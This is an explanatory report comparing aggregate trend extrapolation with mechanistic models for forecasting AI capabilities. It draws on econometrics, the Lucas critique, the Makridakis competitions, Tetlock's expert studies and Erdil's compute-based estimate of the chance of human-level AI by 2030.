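# Whether mechanistic detail improves forecasts of AI capability and deployment

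## What mechanistic and aggregate forecasts are, and how they are compared

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern quantities such as the best score on a programming test, the revenue of AI companies or the electricity that data centres use. The two main methods are trend extrapolation and mechanistic modelling. Trend extrapolation extends the past path of a measured series. A mechanistic model derives the quantity from the parts and causes that forecasters think produce it, such as chips, money, algorithms and data. Some forecasters rely on one method, and others try to combine them. Economists faced the same choice long before AI forecasters did, and they still disagree about it.

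Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes this split in AI forecasting. One method is to extrapolate from what AI systems can do and how fast that has changed. The other is to reason from first principles, for example from the computing power of the human brain and the amount of training data available for a task. Erdil says economists often prefer the first method, while AI researchers and futurists have often used the second.

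### One prediction made both ways

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Suppose the best AI system's score on a benchmark was 20 per cent two years ago, 33 per cent last year and 50 per cent this year, and we want to forecast next year's best score.

A forecaster who works from past scores needs only those three numbers. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so she fits an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. The ratio of right to wrong answers doubled each year, from 1:4 to 1:2 to 1:1. Another doubling gives 2:1, or 67 per cent. This is an aggregate forecast, which she makes directly from the total or summary series without modelling components such as chips and training runs.

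A forecaster who works from causes tries to explain why the ratio doubled. Suppose the computation used to train the leading system grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of computation three times as effective. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, then grew twelvefold a year, and that increase corresponds to one doubling of the ratio. Now suppose a chip shortage means training computation will only double next year. With the same algorithmic progress, effective compute grows sixfold, the ratio rises by a factor of about 1.65, and the forecast is 62 per cent. If the model has a term for training data, a shortage of data would lower the forecast further.

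Both forecasters would have said 67 per cent if computation had kept growing fourfold. Their forecasts differ only because one of them had new information about an input and a model that included that input. Her model also required extra guesses about the growth of computation, the growth of algorithmic efficiency and how much each improves skill, and any of these could be wrong.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares an aggregate and a mechanistic forecast of AI time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Extending the past trend gave 2029 as the year when AI systems would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate. A model driven by computation, using OpenAI's own spending projections, gave 2033.

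Many forecasts are partly mechanistic and partly aggregate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark scores from either a model's release date or its training computation, using S-shaped curves in both cases. Computation is a cause of skill, unlike release date, yet the typical errors were almost the same, at 0.119 from computation and 0.125 from dates on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The best method, with an error of 0.082, used release date to predict a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the score. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models. Still, using a causal input did little by itself to improve the forecasts, and a curve fitted to computation does not explain how computation produces skill.

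### Mechanism, size and detail

Three distinctions get mixed up in this debate: mechanistic or statistical, simple or complex, aggregate or disaggregated.

A model is mechanistic if its equations are meant to describe what causes what, rather than only how quantities have moved together, as in a statistical model. Macroeconomists use different terms for this distinction. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, contrasted nonstructural forecasting, which relies largely on correlations, with structural forecasting, which relies on economic theory and so succeeds or fails with that theory.

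A model can be complex without being mechanistic. A neural network that predicts the weather from past weather can have millions of parameters but no equations from physics. Physics World reported that researchers in Geneva and Karlsruhe found that such purely data-driven models perform poorly on record-breaking extremes, and one of the team contrasted them with conventional physics-based models.

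The model that Whitfill and colleagues built is the opposite case, mechanistic and tiny. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training computation and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, which describes how algorithms improve, E is the computation that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much that computation helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training also take steady shares of all computation, then, given the observation that time horizons and computation have both grown at constant rates, the model reduces to the rule that halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This rule depends on the second equation's assumption that computation,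 not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress.

Splitting a total into pieces does not make a forecast mechanistic either. An analyst can predict each airport's passenger numbers from that airport's past numbers and add them up, without knowing why people fly. Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, reviewed research on disaggregation and found that it can help forecast consumer prices and American air travel, among other things, though she called the evidence mixed. She counts disaggregation as economic theory only "in a somewhat loose sense". If it is counted as theory, theory may get credit for improvements that came from purely statistical forecasts of the pieces.

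In practice, these properties tend to occur together. A central bank's model may be mechanistic, large and detailed, while the model it is compared with is a small statistical model of a few totals. If the central bank's model forecasts worse, the cause may be its theory, its number of coefficients or its level of detail.

### The economists' models

A reduced-form model is a statistical model of how variables move together that does not say why. The simplest common example is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

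yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here yₜ is this quarter's value and yₜ₋₁ is last quarter's. The forecaster estimates the constant c and the number φ, which sets how much of last quarter's value carries over. The last term, eₜ, is the surprise. Longer versions add earlier quarters. As Hyndman's forecasting textbook notes, setting φ to 1 and c to 0 gives a random walk, for which the best forecast is no change. If φ is 1 and c is not 0, the forecast moves by the same step every period. When the series is a logarithm, those equal steps produce an exponential trend, so the straight lines that AI forecasters draw on logarithmic charts are closely related to the autoregression.

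A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series at once from their past values. *Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001) predicts inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, each from the last four quarters of all three. The number of coefficients grows quickly as variables are added. A VAR with nine variables and four lags has 333, too many to estimate reliably from macroeconomic data. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) reduces this problem by pulling the estimates toward prior beliefs, such as the belief that each series behaves roughly like a random walk.

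A microfounded model derives aggregate behaviour from the choices of households and firms. The standard version at central banks is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Households and firms plan ahead (dynamic), random shocks upset their plans (stochastic), and prices and quantities adjust until the plans are compatible (general equilibrium).

DSGE models and VARs differ less than this suggests. Giacomini points out that once economists simplify a DSGE model into linear equations, it has the form of an ordinary statistical model with coefficients restricted according to theory. Those restrictions can improve forecasts even when they are false, because having fewer free coefficients reduces the noise in the estimates. True restrictions may not help if some other restriction reduces the noise more. A forecasting contest is therefore a poor test of whether a mechanism is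 real. In her review, Giacomini found that simple statistical models and surveys of forecasters were generally more accurate than DSGE models.

### Keeping score

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Economists usually summarize forecast errors with the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), which is the square root of the average squared error. The table continues the imaginary benchmark for four years, with scores in percentage points.

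| Year | Outcome | No-change forecast | Trend forecast | Mechanistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| 2 | 61 | 52 | 59 | 62 |
| 3 | 67 | 61 | 69 | 66 |
| 4 | 80 | 67 | 75 | 72 |
| RMSFE | | 8.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The trend forecast's errors are −4, 2, −2 and 5. Their squares add up to 49 and average 12.25, so the RMSFE is 3.5. The mechanistic forecast was closer in three of the four years, and its average error, ignoring signs, was smaller (2.75 points against 3.25). Its RMSFE is higher because squaring gives more weight to the 8-point error in year 4.

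How much one bad miss should count depends on what the forecast is for. Giacomini gives an example from her work with Andrea Carriero on theoretical restrictions in models of interest rates. The restrictions were no more useful than assuming a random walk when judged by squared error, but they were useful when judged by the profit from a bond portfolio built on the forecasts.

The no-change column is the naive benchmark needed to judge whether 3.5 is good. Stock and Watson forecast eight quarters ahead over 1985–2000. For unemployment, the random walk had an RMSFE of 1.12, the autoregression 0.95 and the VAR 0.78. For inflation, all three scored 0.75, so the more complex models were no more accurate at that horizon. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing errors by the naive method's average error on the data used for fitting. This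 builds the comparison into the measure and allows comparison between series measured in different units.

AI scores rise most years, so almost any method beats a forecast of "no change", and the trend line is a better benchmark. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) recommended testing a method against reasonable alternatives, ideally in the situations where people will use it.

The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of rival forecast. A flexible enough model can fit any past data, so Hyndman's textbook recommends testing on new data, because how closely a model fits old observations is a poor guide to how far its forecasts will miss. An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in building or fitting the model. A backtest is an out-of-sample test run after the fact, with forecasts made using only what was available at the earlier date. Pimpale and colleagues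 ordered 38 language models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted their curves to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

Backtests can use information that was not available on the forecast date. Statistical agencies revise figures for output or inflation after first publishing them, so a real-time test uses only the versions available to a forecaster at the time. Stock and Watson used revised data and acknowledged this by calling their forecasts "pseudo" out-of-sample. When the forecaster is a language model, it may have read about the outcome during training. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents can search only web content published before the forecast date, and researchers can refresh the questions so that they postdate the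 models' training data. Someone who builds a model in 2026 and tests it on 2020 also knows how 2020 turned out, and restricting the data cannot remove that knowledge.

Many forecasts are probabilities, which need different scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For a forecast that spreads probability over a range of values, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Both scores penalise overconfidence, which RMSFE cannot measure when the forecast is a single number with no range.

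### What will happen, and what would happen if

An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, and a conditional forecast is a prediction of what would happen if some policy or input changed. The 2033 date from Whitfill and colleagues is conditional on OpenAI's projected spending and on there being no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up research on algorithms so much that progress accelerates sharply without more computation. Their web tool calculates time horizons for any other path of computation, which a trend line can't do because computation isn't one of its inputs.

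The same person can reasonably want a VAR to forecast next year's unemployment and a mechanistic model to forecast the effects of a new policy. Stock and Watson explain why a VAR may fail to predict policy effects. If the central bank changes its rule for setting interest rates, households and firms change their expectations and behavior, so the coefficients estimated under the old rule may no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Stock and Watson say its practical importance was still disputed when they wrote.

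Mechanistic models can produce conditional forecasts, but those forecasts are not necessarily right. Stock and Watson used the same data to estimate how a surprise one-point rise in interest rates affects unemployment under two different assumptions about the central bank. When they assumed that the bank reacts to past inflation and unemployment, unemployment rose by about 0.2 points, with most of the slowdown in the third year. When they assumed that it reacts to forecasts of both, unemployment rose by 0.5 points within a year.

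Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the condition often never occurs. The best available check is to wait, run the model on the values its inputs actually took, and see whether it predicts the outcome correctly. This separates errors in the model from errors in the guesses about its inputs. A good result doesn't show how well the model would do with inputs that never occurred.

### Where the positions part

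On average accuracy, the dispute is over whether knowledge of causes reduces the typical miss by more than the extra estimates add to it.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. Giacomini warns that two methods can tie over a whole sample even though one was more accurate in the early years and the other in the late ones. People who favour mechanistic forecasts expect them to help most at such breaks, although a break can also make the mechanism wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. In an epidemic, for example, it helps to know how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect.

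The disagreement is hardest to settle for things that nobody has measured yet, because there is no series to extend. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems already do passably, but argues that first-principles reasoning is much better for tasks they cannot do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. Another of his examples, an influential 2013 economics paper, supports his argument less well. In it, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do best where programmers could spell out the rules in advance, and deep learning proved them wrong. Erdil treats this as a failure of extrapolation, but the prediction rested on a mistaken causal account of how programs come to work.

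## The case for extrapolating the aggregate trend

Defenders of trend extrapolation rarely deny that causes matter, but they doubt that forecasters understand the causes well enough to do better than extrapolating the aggregate trend. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, recommend "starting simple when forecasting, and adding complexity only if needed", and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add complexity. They argue that even a forecast of no change is hard to beat in many situations, either because nobody knows enough to improve on it or because what people know suggests that little will change.

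One argument for extrapolation is that past scores reflect even the causes nobody has identified, while a mechanistic model includes only those its builder thought of. More computation, better algorithms, cleaner training data and engineers' growing skill at preparing systems for that kind of test may all have raised scores on the imaginary benchmark, while the increasing difficulty of the unsolved questions may have slowed the rise. The past scores already reflect all these effects in their actual proportions.

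This advantage lasts only while the causes, taken together, keep moving the total at about the same rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A policy change can also end a trend, which is the worry behind the Lucas critique.

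A trend line also leaves a forecaster less room to reach a preferred answer. If she has to choose a series, a starting date and a curve, and has three defensible options for each, she can produce 27 forecasts. A mechanistic model with eight uncertain inputs, each with three defensible values, can produce 6,561, and someone who wants an early date can probably find one among them using only defensible values. Green and Armstrong say that complex methods can be developed relatively easily to support a desired outcome, and they suspect that this is one reason clients like such methods. Even an honest modeller's forecast can depend heavily on which values she picks. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in one set of assumptions, about biological efficiency, can move the dates from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model of AI progress by decades.

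A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model is meaningful. Green and Armstrong cite an experiment in which Peach and Webb used three randomly chosen economic variables to explain a fourth, also chosen at random. They estimated 50 such models in each of three standard mathematical forms. By the usual statistical measures, these meaningless models looked about as good as established ones in the economics literature.

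### How a true cause can make a forecast worse

The claim that detail costs accuracy has a simple derivation. Suppose the true process is

y = bx + gz + e

Here y is the quantity to forecast, x is a predictor that everyone uses, z is another cause of y with a nonzero coefficient g, and e is noise with variance σ². Both x and z average zero, and they are uncorrelated. A forecaster with n past observations must decide whether to include z in her model.

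If she leaves z out, each forecast is off by an extra gz. The average square of that extra error is g²Var(z), in addition to the unavoidable σ².

If she includes z, she has to estimate g from her data. Her estimate will be right on average, but it will vary from sample to sample with a variance of about σ²/(n Var(z)). The extra miss is now the error in g multiplied by z, and its average square is

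σ²/(n Var(z)) × Var(z) = σ²/n

Both models pay about the same price for estimating b, so that part drops out of the comparison. Including z therefore improves the forecast when

g²Var(z) > σ²/n

If σ² = 1, n = 40, Var(z) = 1 and g = 0.1, including z removes 0.01 from the expected squared error but adds about 0.025. The false model, which omits a real cause, has an expected squared error of about 1.010, and the true model has about 1.025. The gap is small but grows with the number of weak causes. With ten, the errors are roughly 1.10 and 1.25.

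More data reverse the result. Including z still removes 0.01 of error, but the error added by estimating its coefficient shrinks as n grows. The two models tie at 100 observations. At 400, the added error is 0.0025, so the true model is ahead by 0.0075. A stronger cause would also reverse the result. With g = 0.2, including z removes 0.04 of error, which makes it worth including even with 40 observations.

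The example overstates the detailed model's advantage by assuming that the forecaster knows the future value of z. If she has to predict z too, the possible gain shrinks, and it disappears if she has no useful information about z. A bad prediction of z can make the detailed model less accurate than extrapolating the aggregate trend.

The derivation is also unfair to the detailed model because the extra error σ²/n arises only if the forecaster estimates g from the same short record. If she instead takes a value h from an experiment or from physics, her extra error is (g − h)²Var(z), so in the example any h between 0 and 0.2 beats leaving z out. Even a rough estimate of a cause's strength can therefore improve the forecast if it comes from another source. The derivation counts against estimating many effects from few observations, which mechanistic modellers often do but don't have to do.

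Green and Armstrong report a case in which Nikolopoulos and three colleagues forecast the television audiences of 12 sporting events, using models fitted to 34 earlier programmes. A regression with a single causal variable had 37 per cent less error than two regressions with more variables. The more accurate model was still causal, but it had fewer coefficients to estimate.

### What the reviews compared

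Green and Armstrong looked for studies that compared the accuracy of simple and complex methods, and repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence in favour of complexity. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 comparisons. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the difference, complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average.

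| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error of complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combined forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

These numbers are weaker evidence about mechanism than they seem. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, and they explicitly say that the number of variables doesn't matter. Almost two-thirds of the comparisons are between two extrapolation methods, and many of the causal ones compare a simple causal model with a complex one.

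Fildes, Wei and Ismail compared ten econometric models of air passenger traffic with exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. At horizons of one to three years, smoothing had 10.8 per cent less error than the average econometric model, even though the econometric models used more information. The average model is easier to beat than the best one, so this figure doesn't show that smoothing beat all ten.

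Other results in the review favour more causes or more parts. Graefe pooled the 27 causal variables from nine established regression models of American presidential elections and weighted them equally. The pooled model's error was 48 per cent lower than that of the typical original model and 29 per cent lower than that of the best one. It kept all the causes but dropped the estimated coefficients, which are the source of the extra error according to the derivation. García-Ferrer and colleagues forecast traffic accidents with separate models for urban and other roads, and the split forecasts were more accurate in 76 to 85 per cent of 63 comparisons, depending on the measure. Green and Armstrong count such splitting as simple, but for the question in this report it is evidence in favour of disaggregation.

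The 27 per cent figure needs some caution. Green and Armstrong judged for themselves which methods were complex, and they counted ties in favour of simplicity. They call the estimate crude and don't claim their review was comprehensive.

### The Makridakis competitions

The best-known tests in this field are the competitions that Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised since 1982. Entrants forecast many time series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values.

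Simple methods outperformed more complex ones in the early M-competitions, a series of forecasting contests. Green and Armstrong calculate that in the first, the two simplest suitable methods had 34 per cent less error than 16 more complex methods, over 1,001 series and up to 18 months ahead. Those two methods were exponential smoothing and a forecast of no change, both with seasonal adjustment. In the second competition, in 1993, simple methods had 27 per cent less error than seven rivals. Five of those rivals were expert forecasters with access to causal information, so this competition tested causal knowledge to some extent, though on far fewer series. In the third, in 2000, with 3,003 series, the advantage fell to about 1 per cent. Green and Armstrong think that contestants had learned by then to enter simple methods themselves.

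Neural networks did badly at forecasting for a long time. In a competition that Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos reported in 2011, the typical neural network was 4 per cent less accurate than a forecast of no change. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues compared eight machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones, and the statistical methods did better, according to The Global Treasurer's *"Simple" forecasting methods are still better* (2018).

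Then complex methods started to win. The fourth competition, also in 2018, had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won it with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, which beat the organisers' main benchmark by about 10 per cent. Entries that relied on machine learning alone still did poorly. The fifth, in 2020, used more than 40,000 series of Walmart sales. Its leading entrants trained large collections of decision trees on many products and shops at once, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20 per cent.

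So Green and Armstrong's conclusion that the need for complexity "has not arisen" no longer holds. The reversal still fits the derivation, because a method that learns from tens of thousands of related series has a very large n, and each extra coefficient adds little estimation error. The later winners weren't mechanistic either. Entrants in the Walmart round could use prices and calendar events, which are plausible causes of sales, but they didn't have to specify why shoppers buy what they buy. People who forecast frontier AI have only a handful of short series, so their conditions are much closer to those of the early rounds.

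The methods that won those early rounds were cautious, so their success offers only limited support for a steep line on an AI chart. A no-change forecast has no trend, and Green and Armstrong recommend damping an uncertain trend, which means shrinking it toward zero as the forecast runs further ahead. Extrapolating an exponential for five or ten years is simple, but it is much less cautious than the winning methods, and the figures from the first two rounds stop at 18 months.

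### Experts against crude rules

Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' judgement by collecting about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Experts usually rated the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes, according to *Expert Political judgment* on Jason Collins's blog. For example, GDP growth might be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Someone who knew nothing could give each outcome a probability of one third.

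Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than crude rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the crude rules. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another post on Jason Collins's blog, identifies these models as generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a series from its own past and from other variables. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that it is very hard to beat chance by much on questions about five years ahead, and that people who manage it "don't do better than simple extrapolation algorithms".

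Retellings of Tetlock's findings often make the experts look worse than they were. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, reports that the average forecaster beat or tied some of the algorithms. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers exaggerated the experts' failure. They say that experts forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation, which forecasts from how often something has happened before.

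Tetlock's experts relied on hunches rather than mechanistic models, so their poor showing doesn't count directly against explicit equations. Two of his other findings are more relevant. First, experts who applied one big idea to every subject did worse than random guessing, while those who drew on many sources and tools sometimes beat the extrapolation rules, which is a reason to be less confident in any single theory. Second, LeCompte reports that when experts imagined how an event might come about, they judged it more likely. More detail made the effect worse, until the probabilities they gave to alternative outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Limited evidence suggested that the exercise also made their forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who writes a step-by-step story of AI progress and then judges by feel how likely it is runs this risk. Explicit equations with probabilities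 attached can at least ensure that the probabilities of alternative outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

Causal knowledge did improve forecasts in one part of the project. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 at horizons of up to 25 years, and specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and the comparison with generalists doesn't show whether specialists would also beat a base rate.

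In *Judging Judgment*, his reply to Tetlock, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that certain forecasting models had beaten both experts and rival models in hundreds of real-time forecasts published in peer-reviewed work. He was defending his own field, since he builds such models, which predict the result of political bargaining from what the parties want and how much power they have. Green and Armstrong cite a result that points the other way. In eight conflicts, forecasts from people who had acted out the parties' roles had 47 per cent less error than those of experts in game theory. This leaves the dispute open, because those experts weren't running Bueno de Mesquita's models and the role-players weren't extrapolating.

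### Choosing the series, the window and the curve

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) raised a question about Tetlock's statistical benchmark. It is easy to guess which series he used for inflation, but unclear which series anyone would extend to forecast the end of apartheid. A trend exists only after somebody has decided what to measure, and critics of extrapolation say that this decision involves much of the judgement extrapolation is supposed to avoid.

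Extrapolating AI progress gives different forecasts depending on the benchmark. Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to more than 86 per cent by 2024, close to the level of human experts. Those scores have little room left to rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, scores rose from about 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and extrapolating that trend gives years of rapid gains. Neither score is what most people want to forecast. Developers may also train for a test once it becomes a target, and test questions can leak into training data, so a score can keep rising when the underlying skill has not improved.

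The trend's starting date can matter as much. Sarma and colleagues cite the time-horizon series from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Extending the longer trend gives week-long tasks in the late 2020s, while extending the recent trend gives them in late 2026 or early 2027. Differences in pace compound, so a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

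Different curves can give similar forecasts at first and then diverge. The imaginary benchmark had scores of 20, 33 and 50 per cent. A straight line comes within 1.5 percentage points of all three and predicts 64 per cent next year, while the S-shaped curve predicts 67. The year after, they predict 79 and 80 per cent. By the fourth year of the forecast, the straight line has reached an impossible 109 per cent, while the S-curve is at 94. The forecaster also has to choose the horizontal axis, which need not be time. A learning curve, for example, plots cost against cumulative production.

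Defenders of extrapolation can answer that a forecaster can fix all these choices in advance and test them. She writes down a rule, such as "take the best score on this test, use every year since the first system passed 10 per cent, and extend the odds at a constant rate", backtests it, and sticks with it even when she dislikes the new forecast. Companies that forecast thousands of products need rules like this anyway. *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) compared ways of choosing a method for each series, and Green and Armstrong read its findings as support for giving more weight to methods that have already proved accurate in similar conditions.

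Testing forecasting rules on past data works better for short horizons than for long ones. If the first two years of a six-year record are used for the initial fit, the remaining four allow four separate one-year tests but only one three-year test. If the forecaster tries all 27 of her possible rules and keeps the one that performs best, it may have done so by luck, and she needs data she hasn't used to check.

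A backtest can show that a rule predicts a benchmark well, but choosing that benchmark still requires an argument that it represents the skill or economic effect people care about. Mechanistic modellers have to make that argument too. For each part of a model, they also have to choose which period of history to fit and what shape the relationship takes, so every part has the freedom that critics find in a trend line.

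## The case for modelling the mechanism

Each part of a mechanistic model requires extra choices, so a forecaster needs a reason to include it. The best-known reason in economics is the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that even a relation that fits the past closely can mislead a government about the effects of a new policy.

His main example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The big forecasting models of the time included this relationship, and some economists used them to argue that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

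### How a good fit goes wrong

Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent whenever inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of surprise inflation:

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. For years inflation has averaged 2 per cent, so everyone expects 2. When it comes out at 4, unemployment is 5 per cent, and when it comes out at 0, unemployment is 7. An economist who ignores expectations plots the data and finds a perfect fit:

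u = 7 − 0.5π

The government now decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent permanently, because the fitted line predicts unemployment of 4 per cent at that rate. People do not come to expect 6 per cent inflation until the third year.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
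| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The true equation never changed. The 7 in the economist's line was 6 plus half of the expected inflation rate. The new policy raised expected inflation from 2 to 6, so the 7 became a 9. Lucas thought something like this was happening as he wrote. Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of that period's inflation, but not the later shift in the curve.

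The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own good rise and have to guess whether that good has become more valuable or all prices are going up. Only the first is a reason to produce more. If relative prices have variance τ², and the general price level has variance σ² around its expected value, sellers attribute this share of a surprise price rise to their own good:

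θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Output responds in proportion to θ. When both variances are 4, θ is one half. If a more erratic policy raises σ² to 12, θ falls to one quarter, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by a quarter of a point instead of half a point.

Such errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits affect investment in equipment, assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end next year has a good reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies, though he expected more realistic delays to lower that number. He derived the figure from theory and didn't check it against what firms had done.

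Lucas also conceded a lot to people who extrapolate. He thought his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and he praised the forecasters of his day, who shifted their constants after a run of errors. In the example, a forecaster who does this would raise her constant to 8 after year 2 and to 9 after year 3. From year 4 she would be right every time without thinking about expectations, but she could not have warned the government beforehand.

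He thought that even a model of the mechanism would sometimes forecast badly, because people's responses become predictable only when they understand the new policy rule. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the effects of improvised, unannounced policies.

### Tasks with no trend to extend

The economist in the example had plenty of data, but from the wrong conditions. For many AI tasks, forecasters have almost no data, and Erdil thinks reasoning from first principles works better in these cases. He argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from tasks it cannot yet do, so someone who only extrapolates will badly underestimate its effects.

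He contrasts two old forecasts. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much progress towards human-level ability they had seen in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and estimated that reaching it would take a century or more. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, combined this with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Both predicted dates are still in the future.

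Erdil's own calculation also starts from the brain, which proves that certain resources are enough for any mental task a person can do. He counts computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and lists four sufficient conditions:

- about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the system, his rough figure for the brain
- about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, which is 10¹⁵ multiplied by the billion or so seconds in a person's first 30 years
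- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

The size of the human genome gives the limit on the algorithm's size. Thermodynamics limits the search by restricting how much useful computation could have happened in the whole of evolution.

In Erdil's view developers already have the computation and the data for most tasks, and lack only the algorithm. So his forecast turns on how much computation they must spend before they find it. He puts the total spent so far at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and treats every order of magnitude from there up to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to contain the answer. He expects the total to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success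 by 2030 is

3/(45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or 16 per cent. He then halves the 20 per cent because the whole model may be wrong, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation than a brain does.

### How much the even spread matters

Erdil calls the equal weights conservative, given how little anyone knows about the search. But the assumptions determine most of the answer, as they do in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors. The table starts from Erdil's 20 per cent and changes one assumption at a time.

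| Change | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Computation grows 100-fold, not 1,000-fold | 13% |
| Upper limit of 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 30% |
| Weights fall steadily to zero at the upper limit | 36% |
| Weights rise steadily from zero at the starting point | 4% |
| Equal weight for each FLOP, not each order of magnitude | about one in a trillion |

The last row is silly because it implies near-certainty that the search needs almost as much computation as evolution could possibly have used. The two rows above it are defensible. Unlike evolution, engineers understand something about what they are looking for, which makes success in the early orders of magnitude more likely. But a company that trains a bigger model with a known algorithm isn't searching for a new one, so if much of the computation goes to such training, the amount spent on the search is growing more slowly than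 the total.

History can't show whether the rule is right. Someone who had applied it three orders of magnitude earlier, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would have given a 17 per cent chance of success over a period in which success didn't come. That outcome is hardly evidence against the rule when the odds were so low, and there is only one history to test it on. The 1,000-fold growth is also a projection of past growth, so a forecast from first principles still relies partly on a trend.

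The calculation is more useful for challenging very low probabilities than for choosing between 10 and 30 per cent. On a benchmark where every system scores near zero, linear extrapolation can give a date for success that is centuries away. A forecaster who keeps Erdil's other inputs can get below 1 per cent only by shifting the weights heavily towards the far end, and she would need a reason to do that.

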